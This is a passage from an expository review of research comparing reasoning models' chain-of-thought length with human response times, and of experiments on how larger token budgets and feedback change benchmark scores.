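To try to settle part of the dispute, Hu and Wang ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on the six tasks other than ARC. They considered whether the match with human times would improve as effort rose, be best at medium effort, or stay the same.

Within tasks, the correlations between people's time and models' tokens hardly differed between effort settings, though they ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task and the model. The correlation across the six task averages was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Hu and Wang conclude that a model learns during training how to divide its effort between problems, and that the setting only puts an upper limit on length.

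Their statistical test is less decisive. The three comparisons between settings gave Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43, meaning the results were roughly 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference as if it did. By the usual convention, a factor must be below one third to count as even moderate evidence of no difference. Each comparison used only 12 pairs of correlations, from two models and six tasks.

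On both arithmetic tasks, the models wrote almost exactly as many tokens at high effort as at low effort. On formal logic and relational reasoning, the effort setting made a larger difference, but still a small one compared with the differences between tasks. If the token counts barely change and the human times are the same, the correlation between them cannot change much. Hu and Wang note that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the setting does not change the length of the text.

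A higher effort setting would not necessarily have solved this. If it doubled the tokens on every problem, the logarithm of each token count would rise by the same amount and the correlation would not change, whether the model was working harder or just being wordier. To learn more, researchers would need to see which problems get the extra tokens.

The arithmetic comparisons in the same paper tell us more. Hu and Wang looked at four features that make calculations harder for people:

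- subtraction instead of addition
- a need to carry
- three numbers instead of two
- two-digit numbers instead of one-digit numbers

They tested each feature in digits and in words, on both models and at all three effort settings, which makes 48 comparisons. In 47 of them, the model wrote more for the harder version. In the other, the smaller model at high effort wrote practically the same amount for both versions.

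The setting hardly affected the length of arithmetic answers, so these 48 comparisons are closer to 16 repeated three times than to 48 separate pieces of evidence. A model can also pass some of them just by copying out the numbers as it works, because it will write more when a problem has three numbers, even if the problem is no harder for it.

Carrying is a better test because the problems can look almost identical. For example, adding 27 and 45 requires carrying a 1, while adding 23 and 45 does not. Carrying significantly affected people's response times when the problems were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern at every setting, though GPT-OSS-20B did not reproduce it as well. Hu and Wang argue that a general tendency to write more on harder-looking problems would not easily produce such a specific match. Their argument is reasonable,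 but the match depends on one feature and one model.

### Models that learned by imitation

If a model learns in training how to divide up its tokens, the type of training should matter. Hu and colleagues tested this with distillation, which trains a smaller model to reproduce the text of a stronger one. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with six models that had learned from its chains of thought and six counterparts of the same sizes that had not. They also included DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from.

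| Models | Mean correlation with human times | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six counterparts without distillation | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| Six distilled models | 0.34 | 90.0% |

The distilled models answered more problems correctly than their counterparts, but their token counts matched human times much less well. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a fall from 0.64 to 0.34 means that token counts and human times put 61% of pairs in the same order, instead of 72%. The distilled models did not closely follow the order of their teacher, R1, either. Within tasks, the counterparts' token counts varied slightly more like R1's than the distilled models' did, although this difference could have been chance.

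The distilled models' token counts must have been inflated by widely varying amounts from problem to problem, because multiplying every count by the same factor would not have lowered the correlation. Hu and colleagues instead attribute the drop to a fixed inflation. They divided each model's average token count by its accuracy, and the result was about 2.44 times as high for the distilled models as for their counterparts. They take this to mean that the distilled models lengthen everything by the same factor regardless of difficulty, but a ratio between averages does not show how the inflation varied across problems.

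They also suggest a reason imitation is worse. Reinforcement learning keeps long working if it leads to correct answers, whereas distillation teaches the model to reproduce useful steps and empty phrases alike. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. It included no small models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and R1 is far larger than any of the distilled models. Kambhampati and colleagues' point about R1's training also weakens the contrast, since the reward for a correct answer goes equally to all the tokens in the response, useful or not.

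In the two middle rows of the table, models without special training in reasoning reached correlations of 0.53 to 0.56 when they wrote out their steps. This matters as much for the ordering claim as the fall in the last row, because it means much of the match may come from the problems themselves. A calculation with three numbers takes a person longer than one with two, and it also has more steps to write down, whoever writes them.

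### Problems whose form gives little away

A model might write more in response to a form of problem that is usually hard, without doing any more work on it. Some forms of syllogism, for instance, are reliably harder than others of the same length. To reduce this possibility, Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used problems in which the solver chooses the best explanation of incomplete evidence. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The solver chooses between Alec jumping up in front of everyone and Alec's phone ringing during a performance, which is the correct answer. The difficulty depends on what each explanation would account for, and no logical form indicates how hard a problem is.

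Arthur collected answers from 120 people on 160 such problems. Each person saw 40, so about 30 people answered each problem. The two explanations in a problem differed in length by at most one word, but total length varied between problems and had a correlation of 0.67 with response time. Arthur therefore removed the effect of length from both the human times and the token counts before comparing them. Otherwise, much of the correlation between the two could have come from reading time.

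| Model | Correlation after allowing for length |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning training) | 0.20 |

All eight correlations are statistically significant, so the ordering claim holds to some degree here as well. Model size did not predict how strong the correlation was. GPT-OSS-20B ranked second, well ahead of Kimi-K2, which has about fifty times as many parameters.

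DeepSeek-V3 has the lowest correlation, which might suggest that reasoning training makes a model's effort more like a person's, but the gap was not significant in the fairest comparison, with DeepSeek-R1, which shares its underlying model (p = 0.217). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. Arthur's test appears to treat the two correlations as independent, although both use the same people's times. A test that accounted for this overlap might be more sensitive.

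Arthur suggests that everyday stories are so common in training text that an ordinary model can handle them without special training, and expects a larger gap between ordinary and reasoning models on harder problems. Wang's figures for the ARC puzzles are consistent with this, since DeepSeek-V3's token counts had a rank correlation of −0.05 with human times, compared with 0.16 to 0.30 for the reasoning models. But DeepSeek-V3 solved only 4.5% of those puzzles. When a model fails at almost everything, its token counts may reflect how its failed attempts end more than how much work a solution takes.

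Some of the mismatch between people and models is random noise. A model can write a short chain of thought on one attempt and a long one on the next, and most of these studies used a single attempt in which the model always chose its most probable next token. When Arthur let the models choose tokens with some randomness and averaged 25 attempts per problem, GPT-OSS-20B's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.23 to 0.32. DeepSeek-R1's rose from 0.33 to 0.37 with ten attempts, but the change was not significant. Averaging attempts reduces noise in the same way as averaging the times of many people.

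Noise in the human times explains much less of the mismatch. Arthur estimated this noise by repeatedly splitting the participants in half and checking how well the halves agreed. Agreement was high, at 0.86 after correcting for the smaller groups. Token counts from GPT-OSS-120B, the best match among the models, explained only 35% of the variation in human times that was not noise. The remaining 65% includes some noise from the model's single attempt, but people also seem to be consistently slow on certain problems for reasons that the model's token count does not reflect.

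Arthur repeated the test with GPT-OSS-20B at low and high effort, and the correlations were again close, at 0.34 and 0.30. Unlike Vankov and colleagues, Arthur found that higher effort raised accuracy on the hardest third of the problems, from 54% to 69%. Ordering the problems by token count therefore matched ordering them by human time about equally well at both settings, although high effort produced better answers on the hardest problems.

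### Why a shared order sets no conversion rate

A correlation across problems is useful when only their ranking by difficulty matters. Davidson suggests that content moderators could use long chains of thought to pick out cases for human review. This requires only that the cases a model writes most about tend to be the ones people find difficult, so moderators don't need to convert tokens into seconds of human thinking.

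To convert tokens into time, one needs two numbers that the correlation leaves out. If T is the number of tokens and t is the response time, the straight line behind these correlations is

log T = log a + b log t,

which is the same as T = a·tᵇ. The constant a is the number of tokens for a problem that takes people one second, and b determines how quickly tokens rise with time. The conversion rate is T/t = a·tᵇ⁻¹. It is the same for short and long problems only if b = 1, and the same for two models only if they also share the same a. The correlation measures how tightly the problems cluster around the line. All three of these imaginary models have a correlation of exactly 1 with human times:

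| Human time | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 100 tokens |
| 20 seconds | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 400 tokens |
| 40 seconds | 2,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 1,600 tokens |
| Tokens per second | 50 throughout | 500 throughout | 10, then 20, then 40 |

Davidson's experiment shows that real models differ in this way. Davidson controlled the difficulty in advance by varying the offensive language in the posts. When both posts contained the same offensive term, the choice had to depend on other details, such as the topic or the replies. People took 31% longer on these pairs than on the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 51% more reasoning tokens and Qwen 3.5 9B wrote 306% more, with the other four models in between.

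Suppose an ordinary pair takes a person 10 seconds and either model 500 tokens, which is 50 tokens per second of human time. A pair with the same term would then take the person 13.1 seconds, Gemini 755 tokens (58 per second) and Qwen 2,030 tokens (155 per second). Both models use more tokens on the pairs that take people longer. But at 50 tokens per second, the harder pair would take 655 tokens, which is close to Gemini's count but only about a third of Qwen's.

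The human figure probably understates how much more thinking the harder pairs needed, because response time includes reading and clicking. If reading and clicking took 5 of the 10 seconds, the time left for deciding rose from 5 seconds to 8.1, or 62%, which is close to Gemini's increase. The difference between Gemini and Qwen would remain, because it does not depend on the human measurements.

The problems in these studies are also very short compared with most paid work. Arthur's participants took an average of 9.2 minutes to do 40 problems, or less than 14 seconds per problem. A rate for hours of programming or bookkeeping would have to come from tasks that take hours. In Wang's data, people and models often differ on whether the longer attempts at the same problem are the successful ones.

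## Whether longer attempts at the same problem are better attempts

A correlation across problems says nothing about what happens when one attempt at a problem runs longer than another attempt at the same problem. In this invented example, people and a model agree perfectly about which puzzles take longest:

| Puzzle | People who fail | People who succeed | Model when it fails | Model when it succeeds |
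|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 seconds | 60 seconds | 3,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Medium | 80 seconds | 120 seconds | 6,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Hard | 160 seconds | 240 seconds | 12,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |

If success and failure are equally common, the puzzles take people 50, 100 and 200 seconds on average and the model 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, so the correlation between average time and average token count is exactly 1. But on every puzzle, people's successful attempts are 50% longer than their failed ones, while the model's successful attempts are a third shorter than its failed ones.

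### Wang's comparison of people and models

In June 2026, Han-yu Wang looked for this pattern in three of the tasks that de Varda and colleagues had compiled. Wang used a regression to relate the logarithm of an attempt's length to whether the attempt succeeded. Each problem had its own baseline (a fixed effect), which removes whatever makes all attempts at that problem longer. A positive coefficient means that successful attempts were longer than failed attempts at the same problem.

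| Task | People alone | Six reasoning models alone | Model minus human, fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| Everyday stories | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

On the ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failures, while models' successful attempts were about 24% shorter than their failures. The ratio of success length to failure length was about half as large for models as for people (difference −0.66, 95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50). The stories show the same pattern, although the human coefficient there could be due to chance (p = 0.087).

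Subtracting the two separate ARC coefficients gives only −0.51. The joint fit gives a larger difference because people and models share one baseline per puzzle. That baseline mostly reflects human times, since people supplied 4,091 of the 5,728 attempts. If models fail a puzzle after using far more tokens than its human time would suggest, the joint fit attributes the extra tokens to failure, although the puzzle itself may be the cause. The −0.51 is closer to a pure comparison within puzzles.

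This matters even more for relational reasoning. When people and models were fitted separately, successes ran longer than failures for both. Fitting them together on the 58 problems they shared changed the models' coefficient from +0.31 to about −0.50. Each model also gave only five to eight wrong answers on this task, so the −0.97 deserves little weight.

The data contain only one attempt per model and problem, so the models' coefficient comes from comparing different models on the same puzzle, such as a success by DeepSeek-R1 with a failure by QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B got 380 of its 400 ARC puzzles wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 got 237 of 298 wrong. If the models that fail most often also write the most, the coefficient would be negative even if no model wrote more when it was failing. Wang also ran a version that adjusted for each model's usual length, and the difference was still negative, at −0.94.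 But that version doesn't fully exclude the differences between puzzles, as the main analysis was meant to.

The human coefficient has a similar weakness. The records do not identify participants, so Wang could not compare one person's long and short attempts. People who give up quickly add short failures to the data and persistent people add long successes, so part of the coefficient may reflect who kept trying rather than what the extra minutes achieved.

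Wang also compared the text of failed and successful chains of thought of similar length. Failed chains had about 0.4 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters on the ARC puzzles and repeated more five-word sequences on relational reasoning, but neither difference was clear on both tasks. Explicit self-correction was about equally common in successful and failed chains. DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a separate chain of thought before its answer, also wrote more on the relational problems it got wrong than on those it got right.

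### Many attempts by one model

Sampling the same model repeatedly removes the problem of comparing different models. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, drew 20 answers to each question from four open reasoning models. They discarded answers that had not finished reasoning within 32,768 tokens, then scored the shortest, the longest and a random chain for each question. On 90 problems from three mathematics competitions, the averages were:

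| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% (7,083 tokens) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

For all four models, choosing the longest chain instead of a random one lowered accuracy by more than choosing the shortest raised it. QwQ-32B gained 2.2 points with the shortest chains, which is two problems out of 90, and on one of the three competitions its shortest chains did worse than random ones. The data are better evidence that unusually long attempts tend to fail than that the shortest attempt is best.

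Harder questions still took more tokens. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 13,000 tokens on the third of the mathematics problems it found easiest and 28,400 on the third it found hardest. Within that hardest third, its correct answers were shorter than its wrong ones, as in the invented table, averaging 23,000 tokens against 31,700. This pattern did not hold on the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, where correct chains were as long as wrong ones or slightly longer for all four models.

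These figures also complicate the conversion claim. On the same questions, a model's longest chain had 1.9 to 3.3 times as many tokens as its shortest, so a rate based on one attempt per problem could be far from the model's average.

Very short attempts can fail too. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, ranked ten answers per question by length for each of two 1.5-billion-parameter models. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, one model was most accurate on its fourth-shortest answers and the other on its second-shortest. On the harder MATH set, the most accurate were the second-shortest and the shortest. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also rises and then falls as its attempts get longer, with a different best range for each problem. Researchers call writing past that range overthinking.

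He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add in *To Think or Not to Think* that length matters mainly on questions a model sometimes gets right. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions that Qwen3 models solved more than 75% of the time, or at most 25% of the time. In between, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers. That peak is partly a result of how they measured length, because correct answers tend to cluster around their own average. The flat results at either end are more informative, particularly for hard questions, where longer attempts were hardly more successful than short ones.

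### Why long attempts fail

Longer attempts can be wrong more often for at least four reasons. A hard question can make an attempt both longer and more likely to fail, an attempt that has gone wrong can take longer to reach an answer, a token limit can cut off a long attempt, and extra text can introduce a mistake. A shorter attempt would have been more accurate only in the last case.

When researchers pool different questions, difficulty explains much of the link between length and error. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that on MATH-500, a randomly chosen wrong answer was longer than a randomly chosen right one about 87% of the time for reasoning models and 88% for models without reasoning training. Length predicted errors less well on other benchmarks. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found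 that most models instead scored modestly better on longer chains when extracting causal relationships from text. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its chains and 0.58 on the longest.

Su and colleagues measured the effect of difficulty on response length using only correct answers. They took MATH questions that one model answered correctly all ten times. That model averaged 1,691 tokens on the questions that a second model also always answered correctly, and 2,833 on those that the second model sometimes got wrong. The first model's extra length on the harder questions therefore cannot be explained by mistakes.

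Token limits can make long attempts look worse than they are. Su and colleagues stopped each answer at about 8,000 tokens, and wrong answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000, so some were probably unfinished. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) separates unfinished answers from finished but wrong ones. On puzzles about tracking people's changing circumstances, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were usually right when they finished but often ran out of tokens. Token limits don't fully explain why longer answers do worse, because *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer answers were more often wrong even among those that finished well within the limit.

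Comparing attempts at the same question and excluding unfinished answers still does not show that length does harm. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of finding the answer in each block of 1,000 tokens, stops when it finds the answer, and gives up at 10,000 tokens. It will succeed 89% of the time. Its successes will average about 3,800 tokens, and its failures will all be 10,000 tokens long. The failures are longer on average even though each additional block helps. If the model gave up at 5,000 tokens, its success rate would fall to 67%.

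The failed attempts that researchers have examined look partly like this kind of search. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), failed chains contained an average of 1.03 harmful switches back and forth between ideas, compared with 0.2 in successful ones. Hassid and colleagues counted words that signal a change of direction, such as "but" and "alternatively", and found that DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 188 in correct answers to mathematics problems and 323 in wrong ones. A model that has not found a good approach will presumably change direction more often, so the changes of direction may not have caused the failures.

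Experiments that alter the text give stronger evidence. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) cut off chains of thought partway and told the model to answer. Keeping the first three-quarters barely reduced accuracy. With only the first quarter, nearly half of the originally correct answers stayed correct. Some wrong answers became right after a cut, which suggests that the later text had led the model to the wrong answer. But a second attempt can also correct a wrong answer by luck, so these gains need to be compared with those from rerunning the model.

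Another experiment, *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), used the prompt to set how much models reasoned. It included questions that could not be settled from the information given, where the correct answer was to say so. Models answered these correctly on 77.1% of trials when they answered directly, but on only 62.1% when the prompt asked for the most reasoning. Accuracy on ordinary control questions barely changed. Here more reasoning did cause errors, on questions where a long search for an answer is likely to produce a false one.

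Hassid and colleagues trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on the shortest, the longest or a random one of ten solutions to each of 1,000 problems. Average accuracy on the mathematics competitions was 57.9% with the shortest solutions, 56.0% with the longest and 56.3% with random ones. These differences are much smaller than the gaps in accuracy between a model's own short and long attempts, so most of those gaps probably reflect attempts that had already gone wrong.

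### Removing the word "wait"

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "hmm" before they check a result or change course. If these words work like a person's second thoughts, removing them should reduce accuracy.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked 17 such words, including "but", "check" and "maybe", by making their probability almost zero at every step. With the words blocked, QwQ-32B wrote 31% fewer tokens on the 2025 AIME, and its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%. Qwen3-32B wrote 14% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 64.4%. Each figure comes from five runs through 30 problems, so these changes in accuracy amount to two or three answers out of 150.

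Blocking the words did not stop the models from checking their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false solution and tested its answer in both original equations, but it no longer repeated the same algebra several times. *Oops, Wait* (2026) offers a likely reason why blocking the words does so little harm. Some uses of "wait" come before the probability of the answer jumps, while the model is still extending or changing its argument, and others come afterward, when the model is only going over a result it already has.

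Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) got different results in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*. They looked for points in a chain where the model's internal vectors suddenly became more informative about the correct answer. The tokens at these points were often "so", "hmm" and "wait". Blocking these tokens clearly reduced accuracy on mathematics, while blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect.

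The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. Most of the models Qian and colleagues studied were distilled, and in the Wang and Feng experiments, blocking the words lowered distilled Qwen3 models' scores by more than 12 points on the 2025 AIME but by much less on an easier competition. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reports almost no loss from discouraging such words in a small distilled model on MATH500, which is easier than the AIME. The word lists differed too. "So" and "therefore" often introduce the next step of an argument, and a model may need them for reasons unrelated to second thoughts.

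Ding and colleagues found twice as many reflective words in wrong answers as in right ones. When they inserted a "wait" into answers that contained none, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. Some of the extra length in long chains may therefore come from reflective words making more reflective words likely.

Adding words like "wait" to a model's answers does not reproduce the benefits of reasoning training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. The trained version wrote "wait" about 5.7 times per answer. When the researchers inserted the word into the original version's answers wherever it was among the five most likely next tokens, accuracy on AIME problems fell from about 10% to 6.25%. All 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. A "wait" can help only if the model does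 something useful next, so counting them or measuring the length they add is not a good way to measure reconsideration.

### When further thought is worth its cost

People do not normally spend a fixed time on each problem. Resource-rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science, treats stopping as a choice about whether more thought is worth its cost. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the value of a computation as the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of deliberating. Wang applies a version of this idea that looks one step ahead:

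value of continuing = E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] − κ.

Here sₜ is the state of the work after t steps, V is the expected value of stopping there with the best answer so far, and κ is the penalty for taking another step. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 points, and another minute would raise someone's chance of being right from 40% to 43%. The minute is worth three points, so the person should continue if the penalty for it is two points and stop if it is four.

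Difficulty affects whether a person keeps working only by changing how much progress they expect to make. Someone with no idea how to start a hard puzzle has little reason to continue and gives up early, while someone with a promising idea about the same puzzle has good reason to continue and often solves it after a long attempt. This would produce the human pattern on the ARC puzzles.

A model might write long failed attempts because it overestimates what the next step will achieve, or because its training barely penalised extra tokens. If training rewards only correct answers, writing another 5,000 tokens with a tiny chance of success doesn't reduce the model's reward unless it reaches its length limit. Wang notes that training could also favour features of long answers whether or not they make the answers more accurate.

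Models may make poor use of information about their progress. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer chains on science questions went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1. The models therefore had some sign of trouble available but still produced long chains. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites Fan and colleagues' finding that when reasoning models divide a shared token budget among questions, they respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth. An exam candidate would normally give more time to a question worth 20 marks than to one worth two.

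The account could fit almost any result in Wang's data. Expected progress can explain both why models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones on the ARC puzzles and why they were shorter on relational reasoning. Testing the account would require a separate measure of how much progress a person or model expected at each point.

It does show why the lengths that people and models choose for themselves are poor evidence for or against the returns claim. If people stop when they run out of ideas, another ten minutes might not have helped them, so comparing their short failures with long successes would exaggerate the benefit of time. If models continue mainly when they have not found an answer, comparing their long and short attempts makes extra tokens look less useful than they are. People and models could therefore gain equally from extra effort and still show the opposite patterns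 that Wang found. Measuring the gain requires someone other than the solver to set the budget. Wang proposes randomly assigning different token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem.

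## What happens when models are given larger token budgets

Experimenters can give the same model the same problems with different token budgets and measure how the extra tokens affect its results. These experiments bear directly on the returns claim, but they don't show how extra thinking time affects people's results.

### How to read a budget curve

Researchers usually plot success against the logarithm of tokens, so each equal step along the axis multiplies the budget by the same factor. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of tasks with 1 million tokens per task and gains ten percentage points whenever the budget grows tenfold:

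| Tokens per task | Tasks solved | Extra tokens for the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | |
| 10 million | 50% | 9 million |
| 100 million | 60% | 90 million |
| 1 billion | 70% | 900 million |

Although the chart shows a straight line, each further point takes more tokens than the last. An extra million tokens raises the score by three points when the budget is 1 million, but by only 0.4 points when it is 10 million. The line must eventually flatten, since no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks.

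McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measure how fast a curve is still rising at a budget B by comparing the score there, y(B), with the score at half the budget:

points per tenfold increase = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

A model that solves 47% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 50% with 10 million gains 3 percentage points from doubling its budget, a slope of about 10 points per tenfold increase (3/log₁₀ 2).

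People may also gain less from each extra hour, so a flattening curve for models is not by itself evidence against the returns claim. The slopes of the two curves have to be compared. If a model gains 10 points from each tenfold increase in tokens and a person gains 20 points from each tenfold increase in hours, then raising both scores by 20 points takes ten times the hours but a hundred times the tokens. Each hour of the person's work then corresponds to ten times as many tokens as before.

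Success rates might rise evenly with the logarithm of the token budget for at least two reasons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that tasks require different amounts of work, so each larger budget lets models complete more of them. If the requirements are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from thousands of tokens to billions, every tenfold increase in budget adds the same share of tasks.

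The other reason is chance. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once repeated sampling has solved the easy problems, each additional problem often takes exponentially more compute. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then N independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To have an even chance of solving a problem, a model needs 7 attempts if p is 10%, 69 if p is 1%, and 693 if p is 0.1%.

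### Seven benchmarks and up to 100 million tokens

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran the broadest of these experiments. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also reused the institute's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models.

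| Benchmark | Task | Number of tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Jobs on a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Replies in medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
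| Capture the flag | Small hacking exercises | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 1 | 100 million |

The limits count total tokens. No model could hold that many at once, so the software replaced earlier parts of the record with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. On the five main benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. After each one, the software prompted it to refine the answer or try a different approach. The run ended if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

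McFadyen and colleagues compared results at these limits with results at the largest budgets evaluators typically use. The gains varied greatly between benchmarks. The budget increases were also very unequal, so the last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Increase in budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
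|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench's small gain is misleading because the budget grew by only 37%. All six models tested on it were still improving at the token limit, as were all ten on the hacking exercises. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had levelled off much more. Gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the average gain was 11.7 points, with a spread of 11 points on either side.

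AISI reports that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, so most of that improvement must come below the smallest budget in the table. About 8% of the hacking exercises were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million.

These curves come from cutting the same runs off at different points. If a run first produced a correct answer after 3 million tokens, it counts as a failure at 2 million and a success at 4 million. Using the same runs rules out harder questions or less fortunate starts as explanations for the difference between two budgets. But a run scored at 1 million tokens was allowed to use far more. METR's point about planning applies here, because a model that knew it had only 1 million tokens might have worked differently.

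The curves also can never fall, because McFadyen and colleagues score each run by its best submission, even when the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. An exam with this rule would let candidates submit any number of answers and mark only the best. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved to a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers and the scores did not change.

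### What newer models do with the same budget

Newer models tended to score higher at the token limit on every benchmark except HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues break the improvement into three parts, which they analysed on six benchmarks. Newer models solved more tasks in at least two runs on all six, solved those tasks more consistently on five, and used fewer output tokens on four.

AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra compute. The evidence is strongest for the hacking exercises, where later models gained much more from each tenfold increase in budget once they had begun to succeed. Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath show the same tendency, but with only six models each, it could be chance. On the other three benchmarks, how much a model gained had little relation to its release date. A newer model can also score higher than an older one at every budget while gaining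 the same amount from each increase.

Differences between models also matter for the reach claim. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early on FrontierMath, while most later models kept gaining from larger budgets. Another few million tokens did not make up for whatever the newer models had gained in training. A still larger budget might have been enough, but the curves show no sign that the older models were about to catch up.

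The token savings also count against a single conversion rate. On the hacking exercises that every model could solve, the fitted trend implies that the newest model used about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest, released a year earlier. The figure was about 61% on Terminal-Bench and 78% on SWE-Bench Pro, while on Humanity's Last Exam there was no clear saving. The human time for these tasks had not changed, so the number of tokens per hour fell by different amounts in different kinds of work. (Estimates of a model's time horizon also depend on the budget.)

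AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, and says a detailed analysis is forthcoming. Part of this could be chance. If two models each had a 60% probability of solving a task and made five attempts, the newer one would succeed fewer times than the older one about 37% of the time. Some of the declines could also be real, because training that improves performance on most tasks can damage a method that worked on others. Distinguishing chance from real declines would take more runs on the tasks where the newer model appears to do worse.

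### What feedback adds

McFadyen and colleagues ran every task under two conditions. In one, the model received only confirmation after each submission that the software had saved its answer. In the other, the feedback showed whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned.

| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
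| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Each figure is the difference between the first submission and the best one. Feedback had a statistically clear effect on success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, and the effect was much larger on the exam. On the exam, the models had no tools for running calculations or looking things up. A message that an answer was wrong ruled that answer out and gave the model a reason to look for another, though it did not explain the mistake. Without the message, 98% of runs on the exam ended because the model kept submitting the same answer.

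On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, models could run code, which already exposes many mistakes. This may explain why the extra message made less difference, although the 12 FrontierMath tasks are too few to rule out a real effect. AISI argues more generally that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that extra computation works best when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to judge between them.

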